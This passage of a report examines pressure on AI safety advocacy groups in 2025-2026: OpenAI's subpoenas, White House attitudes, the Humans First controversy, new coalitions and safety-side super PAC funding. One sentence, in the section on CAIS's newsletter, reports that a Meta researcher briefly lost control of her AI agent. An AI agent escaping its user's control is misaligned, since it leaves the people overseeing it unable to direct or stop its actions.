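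American courts also give advocacy groups some protection from having to reveal their supporters and internal strategy. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California shielded a ballot campaign's private communications from its opponents' lawyers. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. Neither ruling blocks every request for a donor's name, but a judge would probably have wanted a strong reason to order a complete list of donors.

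The groups had little connection to the case. Of the four whose subpoenas Page described, only Encode had filed a brief, and it did so as a "friend of the court", an outsider offering an opinion. Delaware's attorney general had also filed one. Page said that subpoenaing a non-profit over such a brief was highly unusual, and that Encode's brief had included information about funding. Such disclosures usually cover who paid for the brief, not everyone who supports the group, so Kwon may still have been right that Encode had not disclosed all its funders.

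FLI had the clearest past connection to Musk, who gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. That made it reasonable to ask FLI about him, but a ten-year-old grant is weak evidence of who paid for campaigns in 2025. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, said the foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. All four groups on Page's list had criticised Musk publicly. Safety groups also didn't need Musk's encouragement to oppose the restructuring. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, pointed out that most people in the field were already sceptical of it.

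The timing fits both explanations. Calvin received his subpoena weeks before the legislature's final vote on SB 53, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still deciding whether to allow the restructuring. Johnston suggested in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* that OpenAI might have wanted to bury its critics in paperwork at that moment. But the judge had also put the Musk case on a fast schedule, and OpenAI had added its counterclaims only in April, so its lawyers needed evidence that summer anyway. FLI's subpoena arrived on 2 October, after Newsom had signed SB 53. That date fits a lawyer's rush before a deadline better than an attempt to influence the bill.

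The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had not seen a company behave like this in 20 years of covering such cases, suggested instead that OpenAI may have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly, without any plan to harass supporters of SB 53. This would explain the poorly aimed request about OpenAI's own governance. Lee said it would not excuse the company, and Kwon defended the requests once he knew exactly what they were. The record shows that OpenAI asked for much more than its case against Musk required, but not that anyone at the company set out to frighten the groups, because no internal message about the purpose of the subpoenas has come to light.

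### How the disputes ended

The closest thing to a court ruling on the subpoenas concerned a different dispute. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in late August 2025 a magistrate judge, who handles pre-trial matters, blocked OpenAI for the time being from further discovery into Musk's bid and Meta's part in it. The judge had earlier allowed some of this discovery, but wrote that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening".

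Calvin cited the judge's criticism in support of his complaint. The criticism supports the view that OpenAI was overreaching in the case as a whole, and it weakens OpenAI's justification for the parts of the subpoenas about the bid. But the ruling did not decide whether Encode had to disclose its funders or its messages about SB 53.

No judge is publicly known to have ruled on any of the subpoenas to the seven groups. After Encode objected, it was up to OpenAI to seek a court order, and there is no sign that it did. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote on 10 October, adding that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Later that month the company completed its restructuring, after the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments on safety and governance.

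OpenAI continued to complain about Musk in April 2026, when Kwon asked the same attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in Musk's efforts to stop the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The trial over Musk's claim that OpenAI had defrauded him by abandoning its non-profit roots was scheduled to begin on 28 April. The jury threw out his lawsuit, according to a PBS headline, but that did not settle whether he had worked with any of the non-profits.

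By then OpenAI was itself objecting to discovery in another court. In May a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to give testimony from the Musk case to copyright owners who were suing it, because the testimony was relevant to their claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). No court made a similar ruling on whether the non-profits' documents were relevant.

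### What the subpoenas cost the groups

There are few documented figures for what the subpoenas cost the groups. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston has not said publicly what his lawyer cost. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that searching the records and answering in detail would be "quite expensive", and that fighting the subpoenas in court would cost as much. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

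Encode had three full-time employees and The Midas Project had one. The groups have not published how many hours they spent on the subpoenas. At an assumed rate of $500 an hour, 50 hours of a lawyer's time would cost $25,000, at least a third of The Midas Project's income in the year before the subpoenas. If Johnston spent two weeks on the matter, that would be about 4 per cent of his organisation's working time for the year. Legal fees and staff time on that scale would be negligible for OpenAI, which investors valued at about $500 billion that autumn.

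The claims about stress and insurance are based only on the recipients' own accounts. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, which is believable. Johnston has not named the insurers or published their refusals. His account is plausible, since insurers avoid customers who are already in a dispute. But he applied only after the subpoenas arrived, and a one-person group that publishes accusations against very large companies might have struggled to get insurance anyway. The refusal that mentioned OpenAI and Musk is the best evidence that the subpoenas were the reason, but only Johnston and the insurer can confirm it.

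## How did the pressure change what safety groups could do and whom they could work with?

A group can count its legal bills and the insurers that turned it down. A chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or work because they fear the consequences, is harder to detect because people rarely announce campaigns they decided not to run. Some of the evidence for a chilling effect comes from public records or the groups' own publications. Some is testimony, often anonymous, and the rest is inference from timing and motive.

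### Access to federal officials

The best evidence on access concerns Anthropic rather than the non-profits. In 2026 some Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump, and White House officials advised against it. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. This is one unnamed official's account, though it fits the administration's public treatment of the company.

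Industry leaders could reach Trump quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks all spoke to him in the hours before he postponed a planned executive order on AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Axios' source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he disliked parts of it and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. It is an inference that the calls changed his mind.

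No official is publicly known to have refused to meet a safety non-profit because of its funding or views. The groups lost most of their allies in the executive branch in January 2025, seven months before Leading the Future existed, so the election explains more of the loss than anything Sacks said later. His departure did not reverse the loss. After he and Sriram Krishnan stepped back in 2026, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council kept up their push to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

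### Federal jobs and fellowships

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had recently worked at Anthropic, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office that tests advanced models for the government. The Biden administration had set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration took "safety" out of the name in June 2025. Before Burns had properly started, the department gave the job to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

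A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The change of director is documented, but the reason comes from a second-hand account. That reason is believable, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk less than two months earlier. Researchers who hope to work in government now have a reason to avoid Anthropic, though nobody has shown that any of them acted on it.

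Fall resigned after about three months. By November the office had another new name, and its staff were reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted that the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Safety groups lost one of the few sources of evidence about advanced models other than the companies.

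Conservative media also examined the field's links to government. In September 2025 Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* reported an unnamed former defence official's claim that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, had deliberately placed people with an "AI-doomerism worldview" in government. The article quoted a 2017 speech in which Matheny urged effective altruists to take government posts, even junior ones. RAND replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

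Two months later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced the funding for the Horizon Institute's fellowships, including $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Such coverage could plausibly make congressional offices hesitate to take fellows and make applicants worry about being written about, but no published figures show that offices turned fellows away or that applications fell.

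### Funding rules

AI safety groups faced the same limits on lobbying and election work as other non-profits, because neither Congress nor the IRS wrote a new rule aimed at them. The threat came from how officials might use existing powers. In September 2025 Trump ordered agencies, including the IRS, to look for tax-exempt groups that finance political violence.

That order became more relevant to the field in April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Reporters soon questioned PauseAI and a similar group, Stop AI, as Goldman (2026) described in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The industry's allies used the attack against their opponents, although the industry did not create this pressure.

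The Capital Research Center, a conservative group with about 30 staff, publishes reports on non-profits it suspects of Democratic ties. Michael Clauw of Campaign for Accountability, which the center has covered, told Politico (2026) that the center gives the administration reasons to pursue such groups. Scott Walter, the center's head, says its research is sound. In June 2026, one of its researchers criticised Humans First, a new AI campaign group. Humans First had applied to the IRS for charitable status, but there is no sign that the IRS delayed the application, so a chilling effect through tax status remains an inference.

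### What the groups said before and after 2025

The message did change. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was best known for its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In March 2025 its director, Dan Hendrycks, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former CEO of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI. The paper treated advanced AI as a national security issue and proposed that rival states deter one another from racing to build it, much as they deter nuclear attacks.

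A year later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) led *AI Safety Newsletter #69* with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The issue also covered job cuts at two technology companies and a lawsuit over a chatbot's alleged role in a suicide. This is weak evidence of a new strategy, since a newsletter follows the news. The same issue described how a Meta researcher briefly lost control of her AI agent, a small example of the older worry about loss of control. CAIS had also already covered malicious use of AI and competition between states in a 2023 paper.

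The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had also written about jobs in 2023, when its letter asking laboratories to pause included questions about propaganda and the automation of work before turning to the loss of control over civilisation. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 listed people becoming economically obsolete first, then lost freedoms and national security, and extinction last. Its signers went further than the temporary pause requested in 2023 and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

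After working on catastrophic risk through SB 1047 in 2024, Encode joined two other groups in January 2025 in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about the companion chatbot Replika. It then returned to catastrophic risk with SB 53.

Child safety, jobs and national security therefore became more prominent, while the most severe warnings remained. People in the field who explain this shift mostly cite persuasion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, after job losses and harm to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Jason Hausenloy, who leads policy work at CAIS, told Transformer in a personal capacity that he valued the focus on "everyday Americans".

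These explanations deserve some doubt, because a campaign group is unlikely to admit that its opponents frightened it. But the dates support them, since CAIS's national security paper and Encode's chatbot complaint both came months before the super PACs and the subpoenas. The change of government may have influenced the groups more, because Trump's officials had little interest in "safety" and a great deal in security, though this is an inference. RAND gave the most direct response to an attack when it told Fox that seeing AI as an existential threat was "not the lens" it used.

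### Conservatives, unions and parents

Safety groups found their first important conservative allies during the fight over the moratorium. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, campaigned against it on his *War Room* show. After the House passed the bill by one vote, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted against it. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split between technology libertarians, such as Marc Andreessen and Ted Cruz, and nationalists who distrust Silicon Valley. Many of the nationalists were still angry that social media companies had banned Trump. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because Sacks, his main adviser on it, represented "Big Tech".

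Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio all signed FLI's statement in October 2025. Its short demand made it easier for them to sign together, because they did not have to agree on who would enforce a ban.

In January 2026 FLI gathered about 90 political, religious and union figures at a hotel in New Orleans. They did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which retells a report in The Verge. FLI kept the AI industry out, although technology executives had attended its well-known 2017 conference. Emilia Javorsky of FLI said this was because companies had dominated earlier discussions.

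The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its backers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Parents RISE!, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. The partners all dislike large AI companies but want different things.

| Partner | What it mainly wants | Where it differs from safety groups |
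|---|---|---|
| MAGA populists | limits on large technology companies and protection for families | many doubt that AI could kill everyone, and some want fewer foreign technology workers |
| Unions | protection for jobs, pay and members' voices and images | they care most about ordinary AI at work, and construction unions gain from data centres |
| Parents' and child-safety groups | limits on chatbots for children | they often support age checks, which privacy campaigners oppose |
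| Opponents of data centres | no new centre nearby, or a national halt | their complaints concern land, water and electricity, whatever the models can do |

Foreign workers are probably the hardest issue for safety groups and their populist partners, because much AI safety research depends on scientists from abroad. In October 2026, Humans First proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Many safety researchers want the export controls, but the visa restrictions would hurt them.

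The other partners disagree about age checks. At a Humans First meeting in Manhattan in March, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if mass surveillance worried them, Spitfire News reported. The organisers also said they supported a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission before a child could use a companion chatbot. Enforcing the bill would probably mean checking everyone's age, and therefore collecting adults' identity documents.

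### Opponents of data centres

In late March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building data centres, according to The Nation (2026). A national halt would also help people who want to slow AI, because companies need new computing power to train larger models. Local victories against data centres help them much less, because companies can build elsewhere.

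Community groups also have their own demands. When environmental and civil rights organisations answered Trump's AI plan with a "People's AI Action Plan", the AI Now Institute published their statements. KeShaun Pearson, who leads a campaign against pollution in Memphis, objected to the damage that data centres do to historically oppressed communities, an objection that would apply even if AI models were safe.

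Humans First made data centres its main cause in mid-2026, with a national day of protest on 18 July. More than 30 people protested in Kenilworth, New Jersey, against a data centre planned by CoreWeave. Most of those who spoke to Transformer's reporter knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The local organiser, Renee Spaziani, learned that day that the group's chair had helped organise the rally that preceded the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. She said her focus was the data centre.

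### The Humans First affair

Humans First began with Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered technology for *War Room*. Allen opposes transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits. He thinks warnings of extinction are exaggerated but compelling enough to build a movement on. In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen said he started discussing a new group in the summer of 2025 with Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run CAIS.

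Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who also worked at CAIS, incorporated the group in California in January 2026. People at CAIS asked Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, who should lead the new group's conservative half. He recommended Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party organiser and co-founder of Women for Trump, who had helped obtain the permit for the 6 January rally but took no part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organised events for Kamala Harris, led the progressive half.

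The group launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan movement and held nine town halls in a few weeks. Its main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from their largest investors.

That month Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, attacked the group in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He reported that the two men who incorporated Humans First worked at CAIS, that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, and that the Humans First website did not name its founders. He concluded that effective altruists had built a "censorship vehicle" and recruited Allen to make it acceptable to conservatives.

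The Manhattan meeting, on a Tuesday evening in mid-March, had about 75 people in the room. About half an hour in, Sacks shared the article and called Humans First "a censorship power play", a phrase from the article. His post drew more than 21 million views. Musk shared it the next morning and called it "troubling".

NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* confirmed part of the accusation. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser, said that CAIS had incubated the group and given it a loan, to be repaid from donations. An organiser at the meeting also acknowledged the link when Spitfire News asked. Allen denied that anyone had recruited him as a front, saying "I have not been head-hunted and stooged". CAIS denied that effective altruism had secretly planted the group and wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better".

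The Dossier then claimed that NBC had acknowledged the core of its report, including that the group existed to make effective altruists' priorities palatable to conservatives. NBC had reported that last claim as Schachtel's opinion. The Dossier also objected that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which it linked to effective altruism, paid the NBC reporter's salary. Similar doubts apply to other accounts of the affair. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. By that summer, Schachtel was a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, the group that Sacks welcomed and whose donors are private.

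In mid-April, a month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that Kremer would be its chair and that it would organise only conservatives. The progressives would form a separate group. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right used different language and worked differently, so the joint group "just wasn't going to work". Transformer judged that the criticism had also played a significant part. Allen left because he wanted a nonpartisan movement, and McCoy later left too. The Dossier called the change proof of its case and claimed there had been no internal backlash, a claim that Allen's exit contradicts.

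The evidence on whether the group was a front for CAIS is mixed. Documents show that CAIS staff set it up and that CAIS lent it money. According to Steinhauser, people at CAIS also looked for a conservative to lead half of it. However, Allen held his views before he met Hendrycks, the group's pledge treated Anthropic as an opponent, and nobody has published evidence that CAIS directed the group after Kremer took over. Schachtel's claim that the aim was censorship is the weakest part of the case, since the campaigns he could point to were about company money and children's use of chatbots.

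The claims about money are also less clear than the accusers suggest. According to Transformer, Moskovitz's foundation had granted CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Kremer said that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years and that Humans First had taken nothing from him. She also said in the summer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, and she declined to say how large it was. The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump group, put effective altruism's spending at $5.9 billion over six years, but that total includes spending on left-of-centre causes and general grant-making.

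Hiding the group's tie to CAIS did more damage than disclosing it would have done. Non-profits often start projects and lend them money, and mentioning CAIS on its website in February would probably have lost the group a few conservative recruits. Because the tie was hidden, opponents could present an ordinary arrangement as a discovery and use it to discredit the group's claims to be a grassroots movement. Keeping the loan's size private also made the group's later denials harder to believe.

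The rebrand did not end the attacks. In June The Daily Wire still described the organisation in terms of the progressive organisers it had said in April would leave. In July Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) cited a Fox News review that found a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had organised one of the protests. But Humans First had invited local groups to sign up, so the chapter's role shows that it opposed data centres near Chicago but doesn't show who ran the national organisation.

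A conservative group had a reason to hide any link to CAIS, because announcing it would have brought the effective altruism label from the group's first day. The attacks on the movement therefore encouraged concealment that made later attacks more effective. Safety supporters are still vulnerable to attacks over secrecy. Public First Action, a non-profit on their side, had publicly disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

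### Links to effective altruism and Anthropic

The best-documented change is that groups distanced themselves from effective altruism. In March 2026, CAIS published a post disowning the movement, whose donors had helped to fund it. Anthropic also kept its distance, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps to write the principles for its Claude models, told a reporter that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". The political attacks were only part of the cause, because Bankman-Fried's fraud had already given groups a reason to avoid the name. The movement's own organisations responded differently, and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up.

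The evidence is mixed on whether political pressure drove safety groups away from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company had had a "far rougher ride" in Trump's Washington than almost any other technology firm, so groups that want to influence the administration have a reason to avoid it. FLI excluded all companies from the New Orleans meeting, and Humans First's pledge named Anthropic. But Encode worked alongside Anthropic on SB 53, and safety campaigners accepted its money for election work in 2026. Encode also criticised Anthropic's draft federal bill, so the groups' distance from the company often came from real disagreement.

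### Evidence against a strong effect

The Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, before the super PAC network, the subpoenas and Sacks's attack on Anthropic, so that vote is a poor test of whether the pressure worked. SB 53 is a better test, because Newsom signed it after OpenAI had subpoenaed one of its sponsors. The second attempt at preemption, in the defence bill, failed that December, when the super PACs were already in place.

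At least five of the seven groups that OpenAI subpoenaed stayed active in AI politics, some of them more publicly than before. FLI published its call for a ban 20 days after its subpoena arrived. The Midas Project investigated Leading the Future's contractors in 2026, and Encode helped organise the July letter in which laboratory employees asked for a slower pace. Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology both endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

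The field also grew. More than 50 organisations on four continents now belong to the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which FLI's Anthony Aguirre co-founded with the businessman Frank McCourt and others. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, in The American Conservative, reported that Bannon and Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026. It also described effective altruism as a "boogeyman" that the White House was trying out, so even some conservatives did not accept the attack. Donors also kept giving, including to the safety side's own super PACs.

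Federal policy also moved towards caution. In May, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that the White House was preparing a way for agencies to use Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's ban. The same month, more than 60 Trump supporters signed a Humans First letter asking him to require government testing of powerful models before release. Signers included Bannon, Toscano and a member of FLI's staff, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. In early June, Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum, which Klare (2026) interpreted as a turn towards caution in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The letter may have helped, but Axios credited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and similar models with changing minds in Washington.

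These facts show that the pressure did not silence the field. They give less information about small groups that never started, staff who chose other work, or funders who quietly turned down risky projects. Observers can count only the groups that carried on, which makes any effect look smaller than it was.

No known survey or study has measured a chilling effect on AI safety groups. A useful study would survey staff and funders anonymously about what they had decided not to publish, fund or sign since August 2025, and why. It could also compare the output of the seven subpoenaed groups, before and after the subpoenas, with that of similar groups that received none. But seven is a small sample, and several of those groups were already unusually willing to fight, which may be why OpenAI noticed them.

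## What did supporters of AI safety rules spend in return?

Supporters of AI safety rules answered Leading the Future with super PACs of their own. Their charitable grants could not be spent on elections, so they had to raise new money. Public First, the largest of their groups, said it had spent more than $63 million by the end of the 2026 campaign. Federal filings show well under half of that, and most of the donors remain anonymous.

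### Public First and its aims

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, two former members of Congress, founded Public First in late 2025, a few months after Leading the Future launched. Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, already led the lobbying group ARI, and Stewart is a Utah Republican. They chose a structure much like their opponent's, with a central 501(c)(4) non-profit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third, also called Public First, can support either party.

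The group wants AI companies to disclose more about their models and supports tight limits on exports of advanced AI chips. It has also fought attempts to override state AI laws, though Carson does not oppose preemption in principle. In an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished, he said that if Washington found a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". Both networks therefore say they want national rules, but they disagree about how strict those rules must be before they override state laws.

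In February 2026, Public First said it would support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. One of its first advertisements praised Marsha Blackburn, the senator who had dropped the moratorium deal, for her work on children's online safety.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to AI safeguards and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (Anthropic, 2026). Birnbaum, writing for Bloomberg in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, assumed that the money would pay for election advertisements, as did many other outlets. The assumption was reasonable, since the announcement mentioned no restriction and Public First was about to start advertising for candidates.

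Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported in April that Anthropic had barred Public First from using its gift to influence federal elections. A spokesperson said the money was for educating the public about AI policy. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. The company still had its Pentagon agreement in February.

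Educational advertising can closely resemble campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Because the advertisement did not tell viewers how to vote, it did not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules. Money restricted to education might pay for it, but not for an advertisement that ends with "vote for Gottheimer".

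In June, despite the correction, WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, still described Anthropic as backing the super PACs that supported Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, in his Manhattan primary. On 21 July Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million. Neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office, and this time Anthropic stated that limit in its announcement.

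The restriction matters less than it seems, because Anthropic's gift can replace other money. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of its own on public education, the gift left that $20 million free for elections. Spending the gift also raises the limit on the group's election work, which a 501(c)(4) usually has to keep below half of its total spending. Suppose Public First Action spends $100 million, including $40 million from Anthropic. It can put just under $50 million into elections. Without Anthropic's share, it would have $60 million to spend, and the limit would be just under $30 million. Nothing public shows that the group came near either limit, so it may not have benefited from the higher one.

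Transformer argued that the confusion had helped Public First, because the apparent support of a fast-growing company made it look like a match for Leading the Future. It suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger". That judgement was fair in April, when the three super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending, but it no longer held after the next quarter.

### Where the super PACs' money came from

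Until April, the filings showed only one contribution from Public First Action, $50,000 to Defending Our Values. The second-quarter filings showed more. Axios reported that Jobs and Democracy, which was then spending heavily on Bores, had received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC.

Jobs and Democracy received money from two sources, and the public can trace the donors behind only the smaller sum. That sum came from the Public First super PAC, which raised about $3.4 million that quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and staff. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. The other $10 million, about three-quarters of the total from the two sources, came from Public First Action, which keeps its donors private. Anthropic says it provided none of that $10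 million.

The undisclosed share is at least as large for the whole organisation. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. More than $60 million therefore came from other donors, and the public can identify only those who gave directly to the super PACs. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) called this part of the funding dark money, the usual term for political spending whose source is hidden.

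The safety side was less open about its donors than its opponent, whose main super PAC took nearly all its money from named people and one named firm. Leading the Future also has a non-profit with undisclosed donors, but it did not rely on it to fund its super PACs. Public First's supporters may have had good reasons for staying anonymous, given the attacks on effective altruism and on Anthropic. But their anonymity prevents anyone from checking whether the money came from many people worried about AI or from a few.

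### Which total is right?

The published totals for Public First differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| nearly $50 million | February 2026 | money raised, according to Carson |
| more than $80 million | 30 June 2026 | money raised, by the group's own account |
| about $24 million | late October 2026 | spending on federal races in FEC records |
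| more than $63 million | November 2026 | spending on the midterms, by the group's own account |

Scripps News reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The report probably combined figures from two dates. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given a quarter of it. Anthropic's total reached $40 million only in July, when the overall total must have been at least $100 million, so the company's share was at most 40 per cent. Scripps News also wrongly called Public First Action a super PAC.

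The $24 million is the firmest figure because it comes from legally required reports. Sledge found that Public First and Leading the Future together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, leaving $23.3 million for Public First. By late October, Public First had spent about $1.1 million more on the general election.

Public First's own figure of $63 million appeared in a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Bores race explains little of the gap between that total and the filings, since the group claimed $15 million there and the filings showed about $13.2 million. Another $3 million went to a separate committee supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing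 Graham, who lost*. Transfers like this do not appear among Public First's own expenditures. Some money may also have gone to state races, which the FEC does not cover, or to advertisements in the final week.

That still leaves more than $30 million unexplained. The most likely explanation is that the $63 million includes advertisements like the one for Gottheimer, other public education, staff and polling. Anthropic's restricted $40 million would have been enough to pay for all of that. Public First has published no breakdown, so this is an inference. If it is right, the group spent much less on telling people how to vote than the $63 million total suggests.

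A wider count supports that reading. In mid-October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported an analysis that put candidate spending by all AI safety groups and individual donors at $48 million. Public First alone is unlikely to have spent $63 million on candidates by three weeks later unless it used a broader definition of that spending or spent heavily at the end.

### The Guardrails Alliance

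Tech workers also got a super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched on 18 June 2026 with money from tech employees, labour unions and parents. It had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Its first big expense was $250,000 for Bores, who lost his primary five days after the launch.

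By October the super PAC and its 501(c)(4) had raised $11.7 million. It then announced $1.2 million of advertising against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. These were its first advertisements for the general election (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

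Public First mostly supported candidates who liked AI rules, while Guardrails wanted to make the industry's money a liability for candidates who accepted it. Thomas told Curi the test was whether those candidates would lose and whether people would see the money as a central reason.

Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails told Reuters that Leading the Future's "sole purpose was to oppose candidates who stand up for regulation" (*OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). That fits the campaign against Bores but not the rest of the network's record. The network's federal committees opposed nobody else in the primaries and spent most of their money supporting candidates, some of whom favour federal AI rules.

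### What the employees gave

Staff at the AI companies could also donate directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counts 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000, in FEC records up to the end of March 2026. Many of the largest donors at the two companies appeared to work on AI safety. The records rely on donors to report their own employer, and Transformer found one person listed under OpenAI who had left for Anthropic in 2024.

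The average Anthropic donor gave more than $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. Half gave $6,500 or less in total. The three largest donors gave $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, together about a third of the whole sum, spread over many campaigns. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in a dispute over safety and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave more than $24,000. Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic staff and Wiener more than $110,000.

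Anthropic said its employees gave as private citizens. In April it set up a conventional company PAC, AnthroPAC, which had collected $119,019 from staff by the time of Transformer's report but had not yet chosen any candidates to support.

### Why a capped donation can be worth more

All these gifts were small compared with the $25 million that AI super PACs had spent by then. But a campaign would usually rather receive $7,000 itself than have the money go to a super PAC that supports it.

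Part of the reason is that candidates pay less for airtime near an election. If a super PAC pays twice the candidate's rate and spends a tenth of its income on staff and consultants, $7,000 given to it buys airtime that would cost the candidate $3,150. The candidate can also use the money for things a super PAC cannot easily provide, such as organisers, rallies and an office. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that an outside group's mistake can hurt a candidate who has no power to stop it.

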